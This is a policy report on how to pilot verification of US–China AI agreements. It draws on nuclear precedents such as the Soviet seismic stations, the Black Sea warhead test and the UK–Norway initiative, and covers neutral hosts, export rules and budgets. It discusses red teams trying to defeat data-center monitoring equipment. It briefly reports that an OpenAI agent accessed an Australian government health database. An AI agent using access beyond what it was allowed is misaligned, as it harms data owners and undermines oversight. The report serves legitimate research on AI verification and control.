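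The two sides signed their agreement before they had permission to carry it out. In early July, with 20 tons of equipment already in Moscow, the Americans learned that they could not travel to the area around the test site. To get around this, the two sides signed a memorandum stating that their research did not require them to record nuclear weapons tests. The first station started work on 9 July, about 180 kilometers from the test site.

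On the same day, the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) backed the agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to inform Washington. It also ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. The Soviet leadership plainly wanted publicity as well as data, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing and was pressing the United States to do the same. A government that offers to host an AI pilot may have similar motives. This need not spoil the measurements, but the partners should agree in advance who speaks to the press and when.

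The United States was less helpful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, the government was skeptical but did not openly oppose the project. But it held up visas. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the shock-wave method that the Reagan administration favored. NRDC could choose sites outside the test range without much official help, but it needed the government to issue visas. The American stations opened in April 1988, about a year later than planned.

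The instruments measured background vibration and how seismic waves weakened as they traveled. These details matter because seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion from its magnitude *m*, using a relation of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

If the rock around one site raises the magnitude by *d* and the analyst does not correct for it, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(*d*/*b*). With *b* at 0.75 and *d* at 0.3, the factor is about 2.5, so a legal 100-kiloton test would look like a 250-kiloton violation.

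The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, attributes this accusation to an error of this kind and notes that by 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had judged Soviet tests consistent with the limit. An AI verifier could make the same mistake by judging Huawei servers against Nvidia power figures, unless two universities measured both kinds of server together and published the results.

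The political effect was mixed at first. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, and NRDC credited the vote partly to its project. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

The stations lasted longer. The US government took over the funding in 1988, and the scientists moved the Soviet stations and added new ones. The new protocol to the treaty limiting weapons tests named three stations in the Soviet Union for American measurements, and two of them, Arti and Obninsk, were already running in this network. Cochran helped organize the project and campaigned for a test ban, but Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, also give the scientists some credit for unblocking the talks. The governments held their own Joint Verification Experiment in the same period, so nobody can say how much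 each contributed.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

Three years later the same two organizations tested whether radiation detectors could reveal nuclear weapons on ships. On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists examined the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta, which carried a single nuclear-armed cruise missile for the test. The Soviet side supplied the ship, the warhead and most of the instruments. NRDC sent five scientists with its own detectors, which cost $70,000 according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011). Cochran had bought two sets, and the spare was needed because one detector broke on the journey.

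This extraordinary access depended on the head of state. Cochran reports, at second hand, that Gorbachev ordered the Soviet navy to provide the warhead over the strenuous objections of a weapons laboratory's director. The US government opposed the exercise. Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, explains that the US Navy did not want to set a precedent for Soviet inspections of its ships or reveal which of them carried nuclear weapons.

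A KGB officer watched the Americans to enforce a 10-minute limit. They collected about 24 minutes of data by adding periods for "setup and calibration". This had no bad consequences, but visitors who did the same in an AI pilot could give the host a good reason to expel them. The access agreement should specify when measurement starts and what happens to data recorded during setup.

The American detector, about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead, clearly identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from about 70 meters away, while two of the other Soviet instruments missed the warhead entirely. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so if a detector records *C* counts per second at distance *r*, against a background of *B*, it can detect the warhead out to about

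*r* × √[(*C* − *B*) / (*C*ₘᵢₙ − *B*)],

where *C*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest count that inspectors would treat as suspicious. Directly above the warhead, *r* was 0.73 meters, *C* was 393 and *B* about 22. If inspectors needed twice the background before raising an alarm, the range was only 3 meters.

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, found that a larger detector or a longer count would not have extended the detection range, because the background radiation varied from one part of the ship to another. Power meters in a data center may have the same problem. If ordinary jobs vary a lot in energy use, a more precise meter will not help much, and the pilot team has to spend its time recording normal work instead.

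The experiment also revealed more than its planners expected. The American team had concluded that such a short measurement would not reveal the warhead's design. Later, by Cochran's account, scientists at Livermore compared the published data with a library of American designs and inferred the warhead's general type. Cochran did not think this harmed Soviet security, but an intelligence agency with comparable data could learn a lot from a reading that looks harmless to university researchers. Before an AI pilot releases its power readings, its red team should therefore try to identify the model by comparing them with readings from known models.

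The Black Sea experiment's effect on policy is hard to show. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected storing tactical naval warheads on shore, partly because no effective verification system existed. President George H. W. Bush announced their removal from surface ships in September 1991, and Gorbachev followed a week later, but neither commitment relied on a verification system. Cochran himself thinks the demonstration mattered more for the political attention it attracted than for its physics.

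### What openness makes possible

The scientists' data remained useful to others. Fetter and colleagues published their results in *Science*, and more than twenty years later Cochran described the spectrum from the *Slava* as still the only unclassified one of a nuclear warhead. By contrast, the US government still kept the yields from the Joint Verification Experiment classified in July 1990, although the Soviets did not object to their release. A host that expects to publish can produce evidence that engineers in other countries can check.

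Chinese and Western researchers already work together on AI verification. Twelve of them published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. They ask how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into claims that each can check. They group verification methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how to develop technology both sides would trust. In March, researchers from the forum had met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China Focus argues that such joint research has intensified even though the two governments do not coordinate on regulation or enforcement.

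Writing a paper together is much easier than running a pilot, which can require a host to open a server, admit a foreign engineer or publish a failure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends unofficial dialogues for the less sensitive exchanges between the two countries, and pilots on real hardware may soon become too sensitive for such dialogues. Still, the co-authors could arrange for a university on each side to host the parallel experiment suggested earlier for UK AISI and a Chinese institute.

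### Small clusters, open buildings and export rules

Many universities could acquire two servers. The University of Manchester's *New Nvidia Chips Accelerate Manchester Research* (2026) reports that the university added four eight-chip H200 servers to its flagship computing facility in late 2025. Those 32 chips, twice as many as in Lucid's testbed, are enough to test whether a given model is running or whether a meter's readings are accurate, but too few to learn what a frontier training run looks like.

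Governments can give academic hosts far more hardware. Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, belongs to a university. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that it went from concept to operation in under two years, while most machines of its size take three to five. Even that is longer than Lucid's entire project, so a funder should look for a university that already has suitable servers and reserve time on them early, since other researchers will want to use them.

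A team with no data center could start at Lucid Computing's site in Sunnyvale, California. The company's *Lab Access Program* gives qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a commercial facility if they agree to publish what they learn. Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips and warns that the site is unsuitable for measuring large clusters. Researchers could practise installing taps and meters there, though a competitor of Lucid's might not want it as a host.

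Security is a more serious weakness. Hundreds of people may have accounts on a university cluster, and students, cleaners and contractors pass through the building. A foreign agency could get someone inside without much difficulty. Since secure enclaves may not withstand such an attacker, the AViD summary suggests physical enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

Using an open model and synthetic customer data could keep a weapons laboratory's pilot unclassified, and would also leave little for a spy to steal from a campus pilot. The measuring equipment and the red team's unpublished findings would still need protection, so the pilot should have its own locked cage and a network separate from the campus network. Most campuses are the wrong place for a pilot that needs a company's real model weights.

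Export law can also restrict researchers who intend to publish all their work. US rules exempt most research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have not accepted secrecy restrictions. The exemption covers information but not hardware, so a university still needs a license to send an advanced AI chip to China. It also doesn't cover a vendor's confidential chip documents, because nobody intends to publish them. If those documents are controlled, showing them to a Chinese engineer in an American laboratory can legally count as exporting them to China.

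These rules can still apply if the pilot moves to Europe, because US law can cover American chips sent from a European country to China. Some partners face further limits, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US Commerce Department added to its list of restricted organizations in March 2025. China Focus lists the academy among the founders of a Chinese AI safety research network. The simplest arrangement is for each side to buy its own servers and build its own taps from public drawings, so that only the test plan, hashes and results cross the border. A university should still get legal advice before the first exchange.

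### When a government has to join

NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had unequal official standing. NRDC was a private group that had told the State Department about its plans and received a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed them. The Academy was a state body whose vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, advised Gorbachev. A pilot between an American and a Chinese university could have a similar imbalance, since China's leading universities are public institutions under the ruling party. The Chinese team might need official approval before it starts but have more influence afterward. The American team could start quickly and then find that nobody in Washington felt bound by the results.

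Cochran met this limit as the Soviet Union was breaking up, when NRDC proposed a joint system to verify the dismantling of warheads in Ukraine. The general responsible for the warheads refused to cooperate unless the US government took part directly, and the US government did not want Russians near its own warheads, so the plan failed. Cochran doubts that the projects of the 1980s could be repeated, saying of such cooperation that "you just can't do that today". Shih and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too say that practical arrangements will require engagement with public authorities.

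The seismic project avoided this outcome because a government agency eventually paid for it and a treaty used its stations. A university that hosts an AI pilot should prepare for a similar handover by inviting officials from both countries to watch, keeping records that a government laboratory could audit, and making sure that its contract lets a public body take over the equipment. NRDC told the US government in the project's first year that it was willing to hand over the stations, and the government took about two years to start paying for them. An AI pilot would need enough private money to cover a similar wait.

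## Neutral states and international bodies as hosts

University scientists can agree on a test plan with colleagues in a rival country, but they need someone else to issue visas and protect the equipment from spies. A third state could do both without being the prover or the verifier, and it could sign an agreement with the United States and China that no university has the authority to sign. Whether they would accept its offer depends on how neutral it is, and a state can be more neutral in some respects than in others.

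### Five things to check

A funder can check most of these from public records:

- The state's alliances, including foreign bases on its soil and membership of blocs that one rival regards as hostile.
- Its intelligence ties, because its security service will probably guard the site and may share what it sees.
- Whether it has a frontier AI company that would gain from another company's secrets.
- Where its AI chips come from, and which government could cut off the supply.
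- Its standing with both Washington and Beijing, judged by recent agreements and quarrels.

| | Switzerland | Norway | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | None | NATO member since 1949 | No defense treaty, but US forces use its bases | US defense treaty since 1951 |
| Intelligence ties | The Crypto AG affair, described below | Close cooperation with the US, mainly against Russia | Little on the public record | Member of the Five Eyes, with a joint US base at Pine Gap |
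| Frontier AI company | None, though universities built an open model, Apertus | None | None, though a state program builds regional models | None |
| AI hardware | Over 10,000 imported Nvidia chips in one public supercomputer | Imported chips and plentiful hydropower | Imported chips, with little land or power to spare | Imported chips, 160 data centers |
| Standing with both rivals | Hosted US–China trade talks in 2025 | Beijing froze relations from 2010 to 2016 | Works closely with both | Beijing restricted its exports from 2020 to 2024 |

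Neutrality also depends on who the parties are. Norway would be neutral enough for a trial between two American AI companies. A trial between the United States and China would require a much stricter standard of neutrality, and at least three of the four states have recently made that standard harder for themselves to meet.

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Singapore and Australia were among its seven founders (ITIF, 2026), and Norway joined in May 2026. *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) describes the group as trying to counter China's influence. Singapore's digital ministry called the founding declaration non-binding (MDDI, 2025). But *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) reports that no other country in the region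 had signed it at that point, so Beijing could reasonably read Singapore's signature as a choice. Switzerland is not among the fourteen members listed in the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, but the group had 25 signatories by August, so a funder should check the current list.

Switzerland is therefore the best choice for a US–China trial, but the Crypto AG case is a serious mark against it. For decades this Swiss company sold cipher machines to governments that trusted them partly because they were Swiss. The CIA secretly owned the company and could read much of the traffic. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. A Chinese negotiator would surely raise this in response to any proposal for a Swiss-built verification device. The history matters less if both sides can dismantle the equipment, because then neither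 has to rely on the host's word.

Willingness is harder to judge, because none of the four governments appears to have publicly offered a site for an AI verification pilot. Switzerland plans to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, which would be a natural occasion for such an offer.

### The case for Australia

Australia looks weak in the table, but it is the subject of an unusually detailed proposal. *AI needs trust*, published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, on 28 September 2026, argues that states without frontier AI companies can lead on verification. A state with such companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their competitors. Australia's own models are far behind the frontier, so it would have no reason to do either.

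The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, given its alliance with the United States. It suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral verification body, which requires credibility more than strict neutrality.

The argument about spying seems too generous to Australia. A country that is far behind could learn more from a leading company's secrets than a close competitor could, and Australia has efforts to develop domestic models. Its intelligence partnership with the United States is a bigger problem, because China would have to assume that anything Australian officials learned from a Chinese data center might reach Washington.

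The Lowy Institute also points to 1996, when negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had stalled because any single state could block the text. Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. This produced a treaty text and a monitoring network, but the treaty has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. A similar maneuver could help with AI if a minor participant were holding up an agreement, but it could not make up for the absence of either main rival.

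The Lowy Institute proposes that the Australian government fund a research program on AI verification, planned jointly by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) and the Australian AI Safety Institute. ASNO handles the country's nuclear and chemical treaty obligations and researches new verification techniques. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025, has contacts with frontier companies and foreign institutes. Neither has a mandate for AI verification, and nothing connects them. The program would be open to universities, startups and data center operators. The Lowy Institute also suggests voluntary pilots in which new data centers include verification equipment from the start. Ninety more data centers are in development, and fitting taps during construction would avoid cutting into cables that customers are already using.

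Pairing the two offices makes sense, since people who can run an inspection rarely know what a training run looks like. But the institute has only A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, which would buy little more than one rack-scale AI system.

Political interest has grown since the article appeared, for reasons that have little to do with treaties. In September the prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. By November the government was proposing an AI safety regulator (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*), and *Monash experts* (The AIMN, 2026) reported academics' comments on whether the government's planned safety mandates went far enough. A regulator might gain the power to enter data centers, which the institute lacks. But after the intrusion by OpenAI's agent, the government is no longer an obviously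 impartial judge of OpenAI's claims.

### How Britain and Norway swapped roles

A neutral host has to help verify something without learning too much about it. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007, in the first collaboration on warhead verification between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Scientists from Norwegian research institutes and AWE, Britain's weapons laboratory, did the technical work, and VERTIC, a nonprofit, observed.

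Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain may not help another country to build a nuclear weapon, and Norway may not seek such help. A Norwegian inspector who learned too much could have put both governments in breach. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how they avoided this. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling its last ten bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", an unarmed state invited to verify the dismantlement of one of them. The exercises took place in Norway, in a mock weapons laboratory built with features that any such site might have. Cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, stood in for plutonium.

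So the people who knew real secrets were visiting a building that contained none. Each team also had to consider the problem from the other's position.

The British inspectors came for a familiarization visit in December 2008 and for the main inspection in June 2009. They handed in their phones and watches at the entrance to the high-security area. Inside, they took notes on numbered pads, which the hosts checked afterward. Covers hid objects that the hosts considered sensitive. In a separate room with few restrictions, the inspectors could use their own computers, for example to compare photographs of the seals, which they had marked with glitter.

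The two countries designed an information barrier together and each built a prototype. The barrier measured gamma radiation and showed a green light if the declared material was present in the container. Both sides had reason to trust the result because the design was shared, the parts were ordinary commercial components, and the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the old one away to examine. The barrier gave the correct result all four times.

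Smaller things went wrong. Seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors also kept asking for more than the two sides had agreed, and the hosts became firmer in response. The hosts noticed that individually harmless answers might be sensitive in combination, and suggested collecting all requests before granting any. That rule would suit a data center, where a floor plan, a power reading and a list of cable types could together reveal what a company is building.

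The inspectors in the exercise could follow the object through every stage of dismantlement, but they could not prove that it had started as a bomb of the declared type. Norway and Britain call this the initialization problem. A verifier of AI systems would face a version of it. Hashes can confirm that a server still holds the same model as last month, but someone first has to establish that the model is the company's real one rather than a decoy.

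In December 2010 the two countries played their real roles, with the United Kingdom as host and Norway as inspector, in an exercise at AWE. The building they used had no part in Britain's own dismantlement work. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to help only when asked. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the containers were made. Fire and explosives rules reduced the time they had. The hosts' vague wording misled them about the purpose of the facility, and they left unable to draw up an inspection strategy. The inspectors in 2009 had reported high confidence and praised their hosts' cooperation, so the earlier success probably owed a lot to a helpful host and a building that contained nothing sensitive.

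Work on the information barrier continued. By 2012 it could measure real plutonium, which the team tested at Dounreay in Scotland in the presence of European inspectors. The barrier checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold, without disclosing the ratio. Suppose that the true ratio is *R*, the threshold is *R*₀, and repeated measurements vary around *R* with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the object passes with probability

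Φ((*R* − *R*₀) / *σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. An object exactly at the threshold passes half the time, and one that is two standard deviations above it passes about 98% of the time. An inspector who sees only a red light can't tell a cheat from an honest host near the line. The team found that interpreting the light for an unknown object was harder than building the box. Any AI check that hides its measurements behind pass or fail will need a margin between what honest provers normally produce and the threshold.

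The initiative also ran student exercises with King's College London, whose researchers distinguish trust (a belief about the other side's motives) from confidence (a judgement based on evidence). Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. The distinction is useful for choosing a host, because a neutral location can add to trust but won't increase confidence if the equipment is poor.

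*The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant 2019) is more skeptical about what this work achieved. Britain had not had its own warhead reductions verified and showed no sign of joining a treaty that would require it. Plant traces part of the program's appeal to Labour governments that kept nuclear weapons over the objections of many of their own members of parliament. Research on verification let those governments point to progress on disarmament. Plant thinks this explanation is too cynical to be the whole truth, but a funder should still ask whether a state that offers to host an AI pilot would ever accept the same checks on its own data centers.

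### The test-ban exercise in Jordan

Between 3 November and 9 December 2014, the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, rehearsed an inspection in Jordan, beside the Dead Sea. Its inspectors had to find out whether a fictitious country, Maridia, had secretly tested a nuclear weapon. Jordan has no nuclear weapons and provided only territory and official support. It gave the 40 inspectors an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, according to CTBTO (2023).

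Jordan beat several other countries to become the host because of its varied geology and its record on non-proliferation, The Jordan Times reported. It already had one of the organization's seismic stations and had hosted a smaller exercise in 2010. An organizer of AI pilots could also choose a host competitively. A public call with published criteria would identify willing states that have not come forward, and would make the choice look less like favoritism.

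Almost everything else for the 2014 exercise in Jordan came from abroad. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) reports 150 tonnes of equipment, over 200 experts and four years of preparation. Kimball, in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, estimated the total cost at $10.3 million, including in-kind contributions from the European Union and nine governments. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) values the in-kind contributions alone at about $10 million. The full cost was therefore probably higher than Kimball's figure, unless CTBTO spent almost nothing itself.

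Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO, said the exercise showed that trying to hide a nuclear explosion was "absolutely hopeless". John Walker, who led the evaluation team, called it successful "on its own terms" and better than the previous exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, IPS reported. Walker's reading is safer because the organizers had designed the evidence that the inspectors were looking for, and no government was trying to conceal a real test.

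Jordan's example shows that a host needs little expertise if an experienced organization brings the equipment and people. No such organization exists for AI yet. Four years of preparation would also be too long, since Nvidia could release about four generations of chips in that time.

### Who inspects under existing treaties

Inspectors do not have to come from the host. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and two colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The paper came out of an online research sprint on arms control and AI in April 2026 at the Alva Myrdal Centre, part of Uppsala University in Sweden.

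In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among several states, the parties did the inspecting in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%. Institutions account for only 21% of all mechanisms, but they conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which one party demands because it suspects another.

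These percentages imply that institutions handled about 21 mechanisms and the parties themselves about 78. If each challenge verification is a separate mechanism, 9 of 21 institutional mechanisms involved a challenge, compared with 4 of 78 for the parties. That difference is large, but it is based on only 13 challenges. Even if these were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the institutions' share of them would run from roughly 42% to 87%. They are not independent, because a single treaty can contribute several mechanisms. The same few states also signed many of the two-party agreements, so 61 mechanisms represent far fewer separate decisions.

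Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters in adversarial situations, and recommend that governments begin by overseeing their own AI companies while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. The data give little support for the first step, because they are about states inspecting other states. They also do not show that institutions are better at challenges, since states may have given institutions this task because nobody would accept a rival's accusation.

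The finding about two-party agreements is more relevant to a US–China pilot. If past practice is a guide, the two countries would want to inspect each other's servers with their own engineers. A neutral state would provide and guard the building, and might resolve deadlocks over procedure, but it would not need to judge the result. Several countries could fill this limited role.

### The United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency

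On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed international systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the United States and China took opposite positions at the meeting but have a narrow deal on AI incidents.

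A pilot under UN management would therefore probably lack official American support. The UN could still help recruit hosts. According to Brookings (2026), all 193 member states had a seat at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva this summer. A call for volunteer hosts there would reach countries that no AI safety institute has contacted.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has practical experience that other UN bodies lack. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites in countries that distrust each other, and it keeps those countries' declarations confidential. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. It rates a shared database of open sources, such as shipping records and company announcements, as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. It rates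 voluntary reports by AI companies as moderately feasible. Full lists of the hardware in each data center receive a low rating because only a central authority could compel companies to provide them.

A pilot largely avoids that last difficulty, because the operator can agree by contract to list every server in the test area and the verifier can count them. The list would be a small-scale trial of something Krawec considers out of reach at the national level for now.

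The IAEA also has some experience of working around military secrets. From 1996 to 2002, it worked with the United States and Russia on ways to verify weapons material whose exact form was classified. The three developed information barriers to do this, but the two countries never used the system. The IAEA has no mandate for AI, and its member states would be slow to give it one. The agency could more easily second a few safeguards inspectors to a pilot as advisers or observers. Baker notes that nuclear inspections covered only research reactors before they expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities. A future AI inspectorate could likewise start with research clusters, which hold fewer commercial secrets.

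### Hardware, licenses and secrets

Many neutral countries lack the hardware and expertise to host a pilot, but this is less of a problem for Switzerland. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which are a generation old, but it has far more of them than a pilot would need, even one that includes attacks by a red team. The team behind Apertus also has experience training a large language model. However, few Swiss engineers have probably tried to defeat monitoring equipment with a state's resources behind them, so the red team would have to come from elsewhere, as the experts did in Jordan.

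The supply of chips is a harder problem to solve, because a country's neutrality can make chips harder to buy. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have given eighteen close partners, including Norway and Australia, almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, while capping sales to Switzerland and Singapore. A new administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the rule showed which countries Washington would favor if it rationed chips again. Before announcing a pilot in a neutral country, a funder should make sure that the servers are already there and that the operator owns them.

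Chinese participation adds to the legal risk, because US export rules still apply to American chips and controlled documents in neutral countries. Hosting Nvidia and Huawei servers side by side could be difficult even in a neutral country, because the US warning about Huawei's Ascend chips was not limited to American companies. A Swiss institution that depends on Nvidia might not want to risk ignoring it. The US and Chinese governments should give written assurances about the specific equipment beforehand. If the US refuses, the funder will learn of its objection before spending much money on the site.

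The last objection is that the host may learn secrets it should not hold. Norway and Britain dealt with this by keeping real secrets out of the building, and most AI pilots could do the same until the parties want to test the system on something valuable. For that, Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center, a facility that both sides have inspected and that can run computations on private data without revealing the data. A neutral state could host one, but each side would have to send the facility encrypted records from its own data centers, possibly including model weights, which would make it one of the most attractive espionage targets in the world.

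A small country's security service might not be able to keep American or Chinese intelligence out of such a building. It would be safer if each side guarded and sealed the computers itself and the host controlled only the outer doors. The host's staff would then hold no keys and see no readings, so they would have little to leak. If either side wanted to leave, it could erase its own records in front of the other and take its equipment home.

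## Who should pay, and on what terms

Even when a pilot has a neutral host, its funder can delay the servers, shorten the attack or end the project before the red team starts. A funder that knows the full cost at the outset can give up that power by handing over the money early.

### Three worked budgets

Published prices cover little beyond the hardware. The Institute for Progress, for example, puts a rack-scale system at over $3 million. The closest match for a larger pilot is the facility described in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which would protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers, partly by using one-way data links. The Institute for Progress cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept.

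Staff costs differ widely between government and AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most US government salaries, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The cap is just under $200,000, so those salaries are roughly $400,000 a year for new PhDs and $1 million or more for senior researchers.

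The table's estimates are based on $300,000 a year, including overheads, for each person at the builder, operator or test authority, and $500,000 for each member of the red team. They also include $350,000 per server and 20% for contingencies. The first two pilots last 18 months, like Lucid's testbed, and the third lasts two years. Only the $3 million for the rack and RAND's range are published figures, and a funder should replace the rest with quotes.

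| | Two servers | One rack | Secure data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware or facility | $1.05M, including a duplicate server for the red team | $3.5M, including $0.5M of duplicate parts | $37M–$50M |
| Monitoring equipment | $0.25M | $0.5M | $3M |
| Builder, operator and test authority | $2.25M (5 people) | $4.5M (10 people) | $10.8M (18 people) |
| Red team | $1M (4 people for six months) | $1.5M (6 people for six months) | $5M (10 people for a year) |
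| Site, guards and legal advice | $0.3M | $0.8M | $4M |
| Contingency | $1M | $2.2M | $12M–$14.6M |
| Total | About $5.8M | About $13M | About $72M–$87M |

To adapt the budgets, let *E* be the cost of equipment and site, *s* the years of ordinary staff time and *r* the years of red team time. The total in millions of dollars is

1.2 × (*E* + 0.3*s* + 0.5*r*).

People account for two-thirds of the two-server pilot's cost before contingency, and the two working servers for only 14%. If each person cost $1 million a year, the pilot's total cost would rise from $5.8 million to about $13 million. A company that donated the servers would save the funder $0.7 million, probably too little to justify the doubts the gift would raise. In the secure data center, by contrast, the facility makes up about two-thirds of the cost.

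An estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, provides a rough check on the rack budget. Epoch estimates that owning and running a very large data center full of GB200 racks costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, a 130-kilowatt rack would cost about $1.7 million over 18 months. The pilot's hardware and site cost more, at $4.3 million, mainly because the funder pays for the whole rack at once and can't spread the cost of guards and technicians over thousands of racks. Reselling the rack afterward would recover some of the difference.

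RAND's range is only a proxy for the third pilot. The Institute for Progress recommends keeping a highly secure cluster separate from a verifiable one, since some verification devices give attackers and disloyal staff more to exploit. The third pilot would also need 15 people to build and operate it. Milton thinks only that many people work full-time on AI verification engineering worldwide, so even a rich funder could not start the pilot soon.

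### What funders have spent so far

Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on technical AI verification for international coordination, and perhaps as little as £5 million to £10 million. Even $20 million would cover only the two-server and one-rack pilots, with about $1 million left over. Milton argues that a £10 million project (about $13 million, or the price of one rack-scale pilot) would put Britain in the lead immediately.

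The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants for hardware that could verify compliance with AI agreements without exposing private information. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million, and the donor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest single grant, $1.229 million, was for Amodo, Milton's company. Another company, Earendil, was to receive $1.342 million for two projects, so the two firms accounted for 63% of the round. If all the grants went ahead, this round makes up between a fifth and three-fifths of all the funding Milton counts.

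In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, announced a further $2 million to $10 million in funding. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, covered prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures for chips, red-teaming, workshops and a dedicated research organization. If Longview awarded close to $10 million, the two rounds together would exceed £10 million, and the upper part of Milton's range would be more likely.

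### Donors, research agencies and safety institutes

A philanthropic donor can pay market salaries, fund a site abroad and let the team publish, all without waiting for a legislature. But donors in this field have views and investments of their own. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, so he would have a conflict of interest if he paid for a pilot on Anthropic's servers. Many donors also support AI verification because they want limits on AI to become possible, so a sceptic could suspect them of hoping that the system passes.

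A donor's terms can also weaken the red team's attack. Longview Philanthropy required teams testing new devices to work closely with the developers. This makes sense for a bench prototype, where quick repairs matter more than independence. In a pilot that includes an attack, the same requirement would let the builder steer the red team toward weaknesses already fixed.

Research agencies can fund work that is too risky or too far from a product for companies. The Institute for Progress wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes. It cites Project Vela as a precedent. Through Vela, the agency, then called ARPA, developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. But Vela's best-known products were satellites that watched for explosions from orbit, so the Soviet Union never had to accept American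 equipment on its territory. A network tap would have to sit inside a Chinese data center, where engineers would inspect any Pentagon-funded equipment as a possible spying device. DARPA money therefore suits prototypes and research on attacks better than equipment for a joint trial.

The National Science Foundation is a civilian agency whose researchers expect to publish, which makes it easier for other countries to accept. It has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, an initiative for technical problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve. That averages $150 million a year, and the two-server pilot would take about 4% of it. The Institute for Progress thinks the foundation should not spend its own money if philanthropists provide enough. That may be right for basic research, but a public grant also gives a government some stake in the outcome. The US government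 had no such stake in NRDC's seismic project until federal funding began in 1988.

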